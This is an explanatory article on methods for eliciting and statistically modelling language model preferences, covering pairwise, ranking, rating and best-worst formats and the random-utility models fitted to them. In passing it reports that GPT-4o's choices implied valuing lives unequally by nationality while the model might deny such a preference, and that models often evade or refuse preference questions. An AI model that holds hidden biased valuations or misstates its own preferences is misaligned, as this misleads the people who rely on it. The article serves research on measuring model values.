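# Pairwise choice, ranking, rating and best-worst formats for measuring language model preferences

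## What are the five ways of asking a language model what it prefers?

Preference elicitation means working out what someone prefers from their choices or answers. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have long used it with people, and researchers now also use it with large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researcher describes some outcomes in a prompt, asks the model which it would prefer, and turns many such answers into an ordering or a set of numbers. An outcome can be a state of the world, a task or an experience. Most studies show two outcomes and ask the model to choose one, but a prompt can also ask for the favourite among several, a ranked list, a rating on a scale, or the best and worst of a small set.

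### Why researchers measure model preferences

One reason to ask a model what it prefers is to describe its values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the risk from an AI system depends on what it is inclined to do as well as what it can do. Their best-known example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny any such preference when asked directly, so the pattern appears only across many choices.

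The other motive is the possible welfare of the models. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) use preferences as a stand-in for welfare because many theories of welfare hold that an individual tends to fare better when more of its preferences are satisfied. They leave open whether models have welfare at all. Companies already act on this kind of evidence. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) cites two cases at Anthropic, the developer of Claude: a November 2025 commitment to question each model before retiring it, and a feature that lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a distressing conversation. Anthropic also includes a model welfare assessment in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the release. According to *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of that card, the company measured preferences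 with pair comparisons over 3,600 synthetic tasks.

Not everyone accepts the welfare motive. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) call AI welfare "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk made without concern for whether it is true. The measurements can still be useful to readers who agree with them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) treats welfare-like states as a safety variable, on the grounds that they help explain what models do.

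In this literature, "preference" means a regularity in answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, say that a model has preferences to the extent that one can explain its behaviour as if an ordering had generated it. This definition does not cover inner experience. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, separates preferences from other things that can produce the same answers, such as pleasant or unpleasant states, judgements about what is valuable, and role-playing. A model that always picks a medical breakthrough over an hour of leisure has a preference in the "as if" sense, whichever of these causes the choice.

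All five formats also collect *stated* preferences, which are answers to a direct question. Some researchers compare these with *revealed* preferences, which they infer from what a model does in a situation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) first has a model choose between 16 values in abstract pairs, then counts which values its chosen actions favor in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. Tagliabue and Dung let models move freely among four virtual rooms and compared the visits with what the models had said they liked.

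### One question in five formats

Four outcomes will serve as examples throughout:

- **A**: a malaria vaccine is approved
- **B**: a library opens in a small town
- **C**: the model gets an hour of free writing
- **D**: a museum loses a painting

This mixture is typical, and the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used include a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid impact and the gift of a kayak. A real prompt would use full descriptions instead of letters, so C would read "You get an hour of free writing." The table shows the same question in each format, with invented answers for a model whose preference order is A, B, C, D.

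| Format | Prompt | Answer | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise forced choice | Which would you prefer, A or C? Reply with one letter. | A | One comparison: A over C |
| Multi-option choice | Which of A, B, C and D would you prefer most? Reply with one letter. | A | A winner: A over B, C and D |
| Full ranking | Put A, B, C and D in order, from most to least preferred. | A, B, C, D | A complete order |
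| Rating | On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), with 4 as neutral, where do you place B? | 6 | A grade for B alone |
| Best-worst scaling | Of A, B, C and D, which would you prefer most and which least? | A most, D least | A over the rest, and the rest over D |

Four outcomes make six pairs, and the five formats differ in how many of those pairs a single answer settles. The forced choice settles one. A multi-option choice settles three. If the model picks A, it prefers A to B, C and D, but the order of those three remains unknown. The full ranking settles all six. Best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff, settles five with only two letters. If the model names A as best and D as worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. A single rating settles none, but after four ratings the researcher can compare every pair except those with equal grades.

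The number of pairs a reply settles doesn't show how reliable the reply is, since a ranking of four options counts as six pairs even if its lower half is guesswork. The count also overlooks variants that fall between the formats. For example, *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of human votes, contains top choices, full rankings, and votes in which people approve their three favourites without ordering them.

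Forced choice is the usual format, despite yielding so little per question, partly because models tend to hedge. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, observes that developers train models to avoid explicit value judgements, so open questions often get neutral or evasive replies. The study therefore permits only two answers. This does not fully solve the problem, since Chawla and colleagues report that in difficult ethical cases models frequently refuse to choose between two alternatives or say they are picking at random.

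A format is one part of an *instrument*, the complete measuring procedure, which also includes the wording, the sampling and the scoring. Hung used five instruments to measure eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes, and found that most of the differences between the models' preferences depended on the instrument. Two of the instruments use pairs. One asks the model for a choice, and the other asks it to predict a choice it is about to make. Two more raise the intensity of a drawback until the model stops accepting it, and the last asks how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. None asks for a ranking or a best-worst choice, so these five instruments don't correspond to the five formats in the table.

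### Order, strength and zero

A ranking doesn't show how much more a model prefers one outcome to another. Two models could both rank four outcomes A, B, C, D, while one rates them 7, 6, 5 and 1 and the other rates them 7, 3, 2 and 1. Ratings do show this, but only under the large assumption that a step from 6 to 7 means as much as a step from 2 to 3.

Choices show how strong a preference is only when the same question is asked repeatedly. If a language model picks A over C in ten trials out of ten, and B over C in six, this suggests that A lies further above C than B does. Statistical models use these frequencies to estimate *utilities*, numbers that are higher for outcomes the language model is more likely to choose. This works only if the answers vary somewhat at random. If the model picks the same winner in all ten trials for every pair, its choices give a clear order but show almost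 nothing about how far apart the outcomes are.

The second gap is that a choice is relative, so it shows which outcome a model prefers but not whether the model considers either one good or bad. Forced to choose between the lost painting and an asteroid impact, a model would presumably pick the lost painting, but this wouldn't show that it welcomes the loss. Fitted utilities have the same problem, because adding the same number to all of them changes none of the predicted choices. With a rating scale that has a labelled midpoint, the model gives an absolute answer instead. Small changes of wording can turn a relative question into an absolute one, or the reverse. Tagliabue and Dung note that asking what a model would "like" to talk about differs from asking what it would "most like" to talk about, since only "most like" requires the model to rank topics.

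*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, uses both types. The researchers showed models transcripts of conversations as if the models had taken part in them. One prompt, which Williams reproduces, gives two of these experiences and asks which made the model "more happy / less sad". Another gives a single experience and asks how happy it made the model feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), with 4 as neither. The wording of the pair question allows for both experiences being bad, but the answer does not show whether they were. The researchers needed another technique to find the zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones on the utility scale. Both prompts ask how the model felt, but Williams argues that the answers do not establish that it felt anything, because a model that merely had preferences, judged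 the value of things or played a role could reply the same way.

### Repeated answers and answer probabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1.0, the draw follows the computed probabilities. There are therefore two ways to measure how firmly a model picks A over C.

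The researcher can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. This works with any model and any format, but a small number of trials gives only a rough estimate. If the true probability of picking A over C is 70%, ten trials will produce a tie or a majority for C about 15% of the time. If the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, the researcher can instead read the probabilities of "A" and "C" after a single prompt, with no sampling error.

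For a one-letter answer, the two methods converge as the number of trials grows. They differ when the model writes out some reasoning first, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning in that run, and only repeated runs show how much it varies. Longer answers are also difficult because they have no single probability to read off. A ranking of four outcomes, for example, has 24 possible forms, each spread over several tokens.

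### Preference tasks and judging tasks

A *preference task* asks the model what it would itself prefer, as in "Would you prefer A or B?", while a *judging task* asks it to assess items against a criterion, as in "Which of these two news reports about the vaccine has the clearer prose?" Both can use any of the five formats. Much of the research on how the formats behave comes from judging tasks, because companies use models to grade texts on a large scale.

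The four tasks of Chawla and colleagues show how wide the category is. They asked models which of two American cities has the greater population, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The first two questions have correct answers. The joke question has none, but the model's answers can be compared with those of human raters. The car dilemma is a borderline case because it calls for a moral verdict, and a reader might take the reply as the model's own preference. The abstract pairs in *Mind the Gap* are also borderline, since the question "Which is more important to uphold" is about importance, but the reply is counted as a stated preference.

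Results from judging tasks may not carry over to preferences. When a judging task has a correct answer, researchers can measure which format is more accurate. There is no correct answer to whether a model prefers a library to an hour of free writing, so they can only assess a format by whether it gives repeatable results, agrees with other formats or predicts behaviour. Models may also refuse or evade more often in preference tasks, because developers have reason to train them not to claim preferences of their own but no comparable reason to stop them from answering factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger. These refusals and evasions may distort some formats more than others. Finally, a judge typically reads two long texts, while a preference prompt contains two short sentences, so adding more options places different demands on the model in each task. Evidence from judging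 can still show that a format is capable of producing a certain bias, but not how large that bias will be when a model is asked about its own preferences.

### The standard pairwise procedure

Most recent work on preference tasks follows or borrows from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes and tested 23 models on them, 18 with open weights and five proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt contains two outcomes presented as descriptions of the state of the world, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0.

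They also ran every pair in both orders. This is the simplest case of *counterbalancing*, which means showing the same outcomes in different positions so that any effect of position averages out. When GPT-4o chose between money and a car, it took $10,000 over the car in both orders and the car over $1,000 in both orders, but with $3,000 on offer it answered "A" whichever option came first. The researchers conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt does not allow it to say so. Averaging over the two orders turns such replies into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict unseen choices markedly better. This improvement shows that averaging removes a disturbance, but it is weaker evidence that the disturbance is indifference, because a habit of favoring one position could also hide a slight but real preference. The model's choices across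 the three dollar amounts support the researchers' reading more directly.

Formats that show more than two outcomes at once need more orders. Four outcomes can appear in 24 orders, although four orders are enough to put each outcome in each position once. A rating prompt with one outcome has no order to vary, but the researcher can reverse the scale. Labels and wording may also matter, so Chawla and colleagues gave the items random labels and used four versions of each question, in addition to both orders.

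Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to query comfortably, so Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs as they went. They first queried a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the answers. Then they queried pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted again. The fitting uses a *random-utility model*, which assumes that the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility after random noise is added to each.

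To test whether the preferences were consistent, they drew groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle, as when a model prefers the vaccine to the library, the library to the free hour, and the free hour to the vaccine. No ranking can fit such a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, and in the largest ones it was below 1%, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, found similarly few cycles with a newer model and a narrower set of outcomes. He queried GPT-5.1 on all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times per pair, five in each order, and 99.78% of the groups of three he sampled had no cycle.

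A model can produce few cycles even if its answers don't come from a single ordering plus noise. Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition, under which a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 75% would violate this condition without creating a cycle. Seven open-weight models violated it more than a single noisy ordering allows in nearly every combination of model and task, and significant violations remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed. In some cases they also found outright cycles. These were judging tasks, and the models had at most 35 billion parameters, so the result does not contradict the figure for the largest models. The test also assumes the same amount of noise for every item, whereas the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise vary between outcomes.

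The cycle rate behind the coherence result is evidence of consistency only within pairwise choice. A model could produce no cycles and still put the library above the vaccine when asked to rank all four outcomes in a list. A model that always picked the longer description would also produce no cycles. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with changes of language, spelling, phrasing, option labels and surrounding context, and the utilities stayed highly correlated, but each variation was still a choice between two outcomes. Another of their experiments posed open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

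## Which random-utility model suits choices, rankings and best-worst answers?

Suppose a language model picks the vaccine (A) over the hour of free writing (C) in eight trials out of ten. To turn that frequency into a difference in utility, the researcher has to assume something about why the model picked C in the other two. A random-utility model assumes that each option has a fixed utility, that random noise is added to it in each trial, and that the language model chooses the option with the highest total. The noise includes the randomness of token sampling. If the researcher pools answers across different wordings and option orders, it also includes the effects of those differences.

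Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, state the idea in a general form. Each option has its own distribution of perceived utility, and a person ranks the options by a single draw from each distribution. On this view pairs, multi-option choices, best-worst answers and rankings each reveal part or all of the same draw, so one set of utilities should predict them all. (Ratings also need boundaries between the grades, so they call for a different model.)

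In this worked example, the four outcomes have weights of 8 for the vaccine (A), 4 for the library (B), 2 for the free hour (C) and 1 for the lost painting (D). The utility is the natural logarithm of the weight, so the utilities are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, each 0.69 above the next. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 80, 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions.

### Pairs: Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

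The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest of these models in 1927. He gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If two outcomes have independent normal noise, the difference between their totals is also normal. Its mean is the difference in utility and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The language model chooses x over y whenever this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

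P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where μ is an outcome's utility, σ is its noise scale, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a certain value. Mazeika and colleagues fitted this formula with a separate μ and σ for every outcome. A simpler version gives every outcome the same σ.

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on human comparisons, has a simpler formula:

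P(x over y) = bx / (bx + by)

where b is the weight. A therefore beats B with probability 8/12, or 0.667. This formula follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side. With Gumbel noise, the probability that an outcome of weight b ends up below some level u is exp(−b·e^(−u)). The probability that x and y both end up below u is the product of two such terms, exp(−(bx + by)·e^(−u)), which is the same expression with the weights added. The better of two outcomes therefore behaves like a single outcome with their combined weight. To find how often x beats y, one multiplies the probability density of x at u by the probability that y lies below u, and integrates over all values of u. The integral comes to bx / (bx + by).

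For pairs, the choice between normal and Gumbel noise hardly matters. If Thurstone's model has equal noise scales and the same utilities as Bradley–Terry, with σ set so that A beats B with probability 0.667, it predicts that A beats C with probability 0.805 and D with probability 0.902. Bradley–Terry gives 0.800 and 0.889. A researcher would need well over a thousand trials on a single pair to see the larger difference clearly.

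Separate noise scales for each outcome matter more. They allow for outcomes whose place in the order is unusually unstable, perhaps because the description is vague. "You receive ownership of a popular domain name", from Mazeika and colleagues' list, could be worth a little or a great deal. But with 500 outcomes, separate scales also raise the number of free parameters from 499 to 998, after fixing the zero and the unit of the scale. With only four outcomes there are six parameters, as many as there are pairs, so a close fit would show very little about whether the preferences were coherent.

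### One choice from several, and irrelevant alternatives

Gumbel weights also add up in larger sets, so the probability that x is the favourite is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options offered. Economists call this model the multinomial logit. With A, B, C and D all in the prompt, the vaccine wins with probability 8/15, or 0.533, and the other three win with probabilities 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067.

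The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice, without assuming any distribution of noise. The axiom, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and choosing y to stay the same whatever other options are available. If every option's probability has a fixed ratio to A's, and the probabilities sum to one, each must equal that option's share of the total weight. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023) gives a modern proof. In the example, adding C and D to the prompt lowers A's probability from 0.667 to 0.533 and B's from 0.333 to 0.267, but A remains exactly twice as likely as B.

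The usual problem with this formula is near-duplicate outcomes. If we add a fifth outcome, the approval of a second and equally good malaria vaccine, also with weight 8, the formula gives each vaccine a probability of 8/23, or 0.348, and lowers the library's from 0.267 to 0.174. But a language model that doesn't care which vaccine gets approved might well split the original 0.533 between the two and still pick the library 27% of the time. The odds of the first vaccine against the library would then fall from two to one to about even, though the model's view of either has not changed. This matters for preference studies because a list of several hundred outcomes will probably contain close variants.

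The formula fails here because the two vaccines share noise, so when one seems attractive on a trial, the other does too. But correlation alone does not break the axiom. De Palma and Kilani prove that the choice probabilities remain exactly those of the logit in a family of models where all the options have correlated utilities. The problem arises when some options share more noise than others, as the two vaccines share more with each other than either does with a library.

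The axiom can also fail because a longer prompt makes the answers noisier. *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (Marley, Flynn and Louviere, 2008) studies a version of Luce's model that covers this case by raising all the weights to a power that depends on the set of options. Suppose the exponent is 1 for pairs and 0.5 for a set of four. The probability that A wins among four is then 0.391 instead of 0.533, and the odds of A against B drop from 2 in the pair to 1.41 in the set of four, but the preference order stays the same. The model predicts that the logarithms of all the odds shrink by the same factor, which would not happen with near-duplicates.

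Pair questions cannot test whether a language model obeys the axiom, because they never include a third option. A researcher who fits utilities to pairs and then uses the logit to predict a choice among four options still assumes that the axiom holds.

### Rankings as a series of choices

A ranking can be treated as several choices in a row: the favourite from the whole set, the favourite from what remains, and so on down. For the order ABCD this gives

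8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.203

The result is the Plackett–Luce model. In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) defined probabilities over all possible orders of a set of objects and applied them to data that included election votes. His general scheme can have up to r! − 1 parameters for r objects, or 23 for four outcomes. The commonly used version needs only the weights, so it has three free parameters for four outcomes. Even if each outcome from A to D has twice the weight of the next, the most likely order appears in only a fifth of the replies.

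With Gumbel noise, sorting one draw of the four utilities from highest to lowest gives exactly the same ranking probabilities as the series of choices, so the series needs no further assumption. A also ranks above B in two thirds of all rankings, the same rate as in a separate pair question. Researchers can therefore fit pairs, single choices and rankings together if the language model uses the same utilities and the same amount of noise in each.

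It is safer to treat a ranking of four items as three successive choices, as Plackett–Luce does, than to split it into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry to them. Splitting ABCD gives six comparisons. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.169 instead of 0.203, because six independent comparisons can come out in 64 ways and only 24 of these form an order. Splitting also makes the estimates look more certain than they are, because it counts one reply as six.

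Plackett–Luce assumes the same amount of random error in the choice between the last two outcomes as in the choice of the favourite. If a language model ranks the top of a list consistently but orders the rest almost at random, the fit will push the lower utilities together, as if the model were indifferent between those outcomes. One remedy is to fit only the upper ranks. For example, the probability of ranking A first and B second, with the others in any order, is 8/15 × 4/7, or 0.305.

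### The direction of a ranking

Instead of starting from the favourite, one could build the ranking from the bottom. Choose the worst of the four, then the worst of the remaining three, then the worse of the last two. The natural weights for this are the reciprocals, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, since an outcome that is twice as likely to win a pair is half as likely to lose it. On pairs, the two constructions agree completely. On longer rankings they do not. The order BACD has these probabilities:

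- From the best down: 4/15 × 8/11 × 2/3 = 0.129
- From the worst up: 8/15 × 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.102

The disagreement extends to the favourite. A comes first in 53% of rankings built from the best down, and in 60% of those built from the worst up. (The order ABCD happens to have probability 0.203 either way, but only because the four utilities are evenly spaced.)

De Palma and Kilani prove that a better choice of weights cannot fix this. If Luce's axiom holds for both best and worst choices, all the options must be equally likely to be chosen as best, so the language model would have no preferences among them. They also give an older explanation, which is that the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Reversing the sign of the noise changes its distribution, so noise that gives a simple formula for the best gives a complicated one for the worst. Normal noise is symmetric, so reversing the signs of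 the utilities in Thurstone's model gives the same probabilities for the reversed rankings.

Thurstone's model is symmetric but harder to compute. The probability of a ranking is an integral over every combination of utilities that falls in that order, and it has no simple formula for more than a few options. Azari Soufiani and colleagues handle these integrals by simulation, alternating between drawing plausible utilities for each ranking and updating the parameters.

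The wording of the prompt may suggest whether a language model ranks from the top or from the bottom. If the prompt asks for a list from most to least preferred, the model writes its favourite first, so a series of choices from the top is a reasonable description. If the prompt asks for the least preferred first, a series of choices from the bottom seems the better guess. A model that reasons at length before replying may settle the order in some other way, so a careful study would fit both versions and compare how well they predict new rankings.

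### Best-worst answers

A best-worst answer raises the same problem in a smaller form, because it combines a choice of the best with a choice of the worst. *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley and Louviere, 2005) develops three overlapping classes of model for such data, which differ in how they relate the two choices. The best-known model, MaxDiff, gives the format its other name and treats the answer as a single choice among ordered pairs of a best and a different worst. Four outcomes give 12 such pairs, and the probability of each is proportional to the weight of the best divided by the weight of the worst. For A and D this ratio is 8, and the 12 ratios sum to 24.125, so "A best, D worst" has probability 8/24.125, or 0.332. The model is called MaxDiff because the pair with the greatest difference in utility is always the most likely.

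Sequential models split the answer into two steps. If the language model picks the best first, it picks A with probability 8/15. It then uses the reciprocal weights to pick the worst of B, C and D, and picks D with probability 0.571. The probability of the full answer is the product, 0.305. De Palma and Kilani point out that most software packages fit this sequential model under the name MaxDiff, so the name alone doesn't show which formula produced a report's utilities.

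They also derive the probabilities for a language model that ranks all the outcomes by a single draw of Gumbel utilities, then names the best and worst. Such a model answers "A best, D worst" when its ranking is ABCD or ACBD, so the probability of that answer is the sum of the two rankings' Plackett–Luce probabilities, 0.325. The table compares the models on this answer and one other.

| Model | A best, D worst | B best, D worst |
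|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff, a single choice among 12 combinations | 0.332 | 0.166 |
| Sequential, best first | 0.305 | 0.164 |
| Sequential, worst first | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Both ends of one Gumbel ranking | 0.325 | 0.172 |

These differences are so small that a researcher would need about 1,200 replies to the same question to separate 0.332 from 0.305 by two standard errors. The choice of model will seldom change the order of the outcomes, but a researcher combining best-worst answers with rankings has a reason to prefer the model in the last row, because it uses the same draws as Plackett–Luce.

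MaxDiff can be tested without fitting any utilities. One of the conditions that Marley and colleagues show characterise it is that the probability of an answer times the probability of its reverse must be the same for every pair in the set. The probability of "A best, D worst" times that of "D best, A worst" must equal the probability of "B best, C worst" times that of "C best, B worst". In the example both products are 0.0017. The test is hard to run because it relies on rare answers. The language model should name the lost painting as best and the vaccine as worst only about once in 190 replies, and one with firmer preferences might never do so.

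De Palma and Kilani supply a more general check, which applies to any random-utility model whatever the shape of its noise. If best and worst answers both come from the same distribution of rankings, the best answers alone determine the worst ones. For three outcomes, the probability that D is the worst of B, C and D is

1 − P(D over B) − P(D over C) + P(D is best of the three)

With the example weights this is 1 − 0.200 − 0.333 + 0.143, or 0.610. A researcher could estimate the three terms from ordinary choice prompts, then ask "Which would you prefer least?" and see whether the model names D about 61% of the time. A clear difference would mean that no single distribution of rankings fits both kinds of answer, and that asking for the worst does more than reverse the question about the best. De Palma and Kilani concede in a footnote that real choices of this kind may not be consistent.

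### Ties and unanimous answers

None of these models allows for indifference, so they need a probability for ties if the prompt permits "no preference" as an answer. A common extension of Bradley–Terry gives a tie its own weight, proportional to the square root of the product of the two outcomes' weights. With a proportionality constant of 0.5, the probabilities for A against B are 0.54 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.19 for a tie. The probability of a tie between A and D is only 0.14, because their utilities are further apart. Thurstone's model can allow for ties by treating the answer as a tie whenever the two totals differ by less than a fixed threshold.

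Under forced choice, a language model cannot report indifference. Chawla and colleagues add a parameter α for the share of trials in which the language model in effect picks at random. The probability of choosing x becomes α/2 plus (1 − α) times the Bradley–Terry probability. With α at 0.1, no outcome can be chosen more than 95% of the time, however large its advantage. This suits a language model whose answers occasionally state that the pick was random. Unlike a tie model, it makes a random pick equally likely for every pair, however close the outcomes are in utility.

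Leaving out ties makes preferences look firmer than they are. In the human data on jokes that Chawla and colleagues used, five annotators judged each pair and could answer that neither joke was funnier, but the researchers kept only the definite votes. If three annotators saw no difference and two chose the same joke, the remaining votes would be unanimous.

When one option wins every trial, the results can't determine the size of the utility gap. Suppose A beats C in all ten trials. Under Bradley–Terry, ten straight wins have probability 0.615 if the utility gap is 3, 0.935 if it is 5 and more than 0.999 if it is 10. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The ten wins therefore give a rough minimum for the strength of the preference but no upper limit.

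Other pairs can supply the limit. If A beats B in eight trials of ten, and B beats C in seven, these results alone put A about 2.2 above C. The utilities are all finite only if, for every way of dividing the outcomes into two groups, at least one outcome in each group has beaten an outcome in the other. The human votes on the car dilemmas did not meet this condition, because the 60 types of pedestrian they covered split into groups of 54 and 6. Chawla and colleagues drew their 50 items from the larger group.

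Another solution is a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any answers about how large utility gaps are likely to be. Chawla and colleagues use one in which the gap between any two items has a standard deviation of 1, which guarantees a finite estimate for every dataset. But if no other comparisons connect a pair, the prior determines the size of the estimated gap. If A won all ten comparisons with B, their prior would give a gap of about 1.6, which corresponds to A winning 84% of the time. A prior three times as wide would give 3.3, or 96%, from the same ten answers.

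Large language models often answer the same way every time, which affects any claim about how much more a model values one outcome than another. Mazeika and colleagues query pairs with similar utilities, which should help because those pairs are the most likely to produce mixed answers. Their optional last step seems less helpful here. It adds the fitted utility model's confident predictions for unqueried pairs to the data as if they were answers, then refits the model. These predictions add no new information about the size of a gap. Reading the language model's answer probabilities may help more. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 would look the same in ten trials, but under Bradley–Terry they correspond to utility gaps of 4.6 and 9.2. It is a separate question whether such extreme probabilities reflect the strength of a preference or merely how sharply training has concentrated the model's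 answers.

### Does one set of utilities fit?

All of this assumes that a single set of utilities underlies the answers. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption with seven models on their four judging tasks, each with 50 items and so 1,225 pairs.

The strict condition in their test, *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x's win rate over z is at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. For every three items, the researchers recorded how far x's win rate over z fell short, then averaged the shortfalls. Because a finite number of trials will produce some shortfall by chance, they estimated how much to expect by fitting a curve in which the chance of winning can only rise with the difference between two items' average win rates, then simulating 1,000 datasets from it. They justify using average win rates with an approximation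 that works best when the items' scores are close together, so the comparison may be less exact where most answers are unanimous.

With wording and order held fixed, the real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones in all 28 combinations of model and task, but by widely varying amounts. The excess was a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092, or about nine percentage points per group of three, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

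Chawla and colleagues attribute this to each model containing several orderings and using one of them in each trial. For example, a language model might rank the vaccine first, the library second and the free hour third in 60% of trials, and the free hour first, the vaccine second and the library third in the other 40%. It would always prefer the vaccine to the library, and would prefer the library to the free hour 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would then require it to prefer the vaccine to the free hour every time, but it would do so in only 60% of trials, even though each ordering is consistent. A mixture of three orderings can even produce a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for elections in the eighteenth century.

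To look for such orderings, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own coin-toss parameter. They counted the orderings by how evenly the answers were spread among them, so one dominant ordering gives a count of 1 and five equal ones give 5. When they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The improvement was largest on half-lives and car dilemmas, and there was little or none on jokes and cities.

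Some of the orderings are easy to interpret. In the human votes on the car dilemmas, the largest component accounts for 59% of the comparisons and ranks children and pregnant women high. Another accounts for 26% and ranks doctors and executives high instead. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, whose rank correlation with the largest human component's is 0.68. On the factual tasks, the components look more like confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

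The mixture explains the failed transitivity test less well than these examples suggest. It found only one ordering in eight of the 28 combinations, yet all eight failed the test. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the mixture assigns a single component even though the shortfall exceeds chance by 0.077, one of the larger figures in the study. Something other than multiple orderings must explain that failure. DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas, with a count of 4.89, and OLMo on cities, with 4.86, came close to the maximum of five components that the researchers allowed. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so those two counts probably show only that there are many orderings.

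Unequal noise is a possible alternative explanation. Chawla and colleagues state that all random-utility models obey strong stochastic transitivity and name Thurstone's among them, but this is true only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. Thurstone's model as Mazeika and colleagues fit it does not have to obey the condition. Suppose the three outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Mean utility | Standard deviation of the noise |
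|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 2 | 10 |
| Library | 1 | 0.1 |
| Free hour | 0 | 0.1 |

The formula gives a probability of 0.54 for the vaccine over the library, about 1 for the library over the free hour, and 0.58 for the vaccine over the free hour. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be about 1. The condition fails by a wide margin, even though the options have a single ordering, because the vaccine's noise is much larger than its advantage.

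The other items determine whether the researchers' averaged measure would detect this, because the measure first sorts each group of three by average win rate. With only these three outcomes, the library would come first and the measured shortfall would be zero. With 47 more outcomes, each with a mean of 1.5 and a noise scale of 0.1, the vaccine would come first and the shortfall would be 0.42. Unequal noise can therefore produce failures like those the study reports. The study rules out a single ordering with the same noise for every item, but its test doesn't support the broader conclusion that no single ordering can explain the answers. It compared the mixture only with Bradley–Terry models, so it cannot show how much of the mixture's advantage Thurstone's model would match.

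In Thurstone's model with independent noise, unequal noise cannot make majority choices form a cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle in the model GPT-OSS 20B, which tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Counting these cycles, with an allowance for chance, would separate the two explanations better than the average shortfall does.

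Choices between two unstable items would also help distinguish a mixture of orderings from large item-specific noise. A single item like Denver, which jumps between the top and bottom of the list, looks much the same in either case. If two such items have independent noise, choices between them should be close to even unless their means are very far apart. If they rise and fall together because the model is switching between orderings, one can still beat the other almost every time. Correlated noise within a single ordering would have the same effect, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish it from a mixture.

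## What do numeric ratings measure, and how are they modelled?

A rating prompt shows a single outcome, so statistical models of ratings compare it with fixed *thresholds* that separate the grades, rather than with another outcome. As in the pair models, each outcome has a utility plus random noise. A scale with three grades has two thresholds. The language model gives a 1 if the total of utility and noise is below the lower threshold, a 2 if it is between the two, and a 3 if it is above the upper one.

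### From utilities to grades

Suppose the four outcomes have the same utilities as before, 2.08 for the vaccine (A), 1.39 for the library (B), 0.69 for the free hour (C) and 0 for the lost painting (D), and the thresholds are 0.35 and 1.04. Without noise, D gets a 1, C gets a 2, and A and B both get a 3. A pair question would show that the model prefers the vaccine to the library, but the ratings would not, however often the researcher repeated them.

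Noise brings the difference back. The *ordered logit* model assumes that the noise has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. This gives

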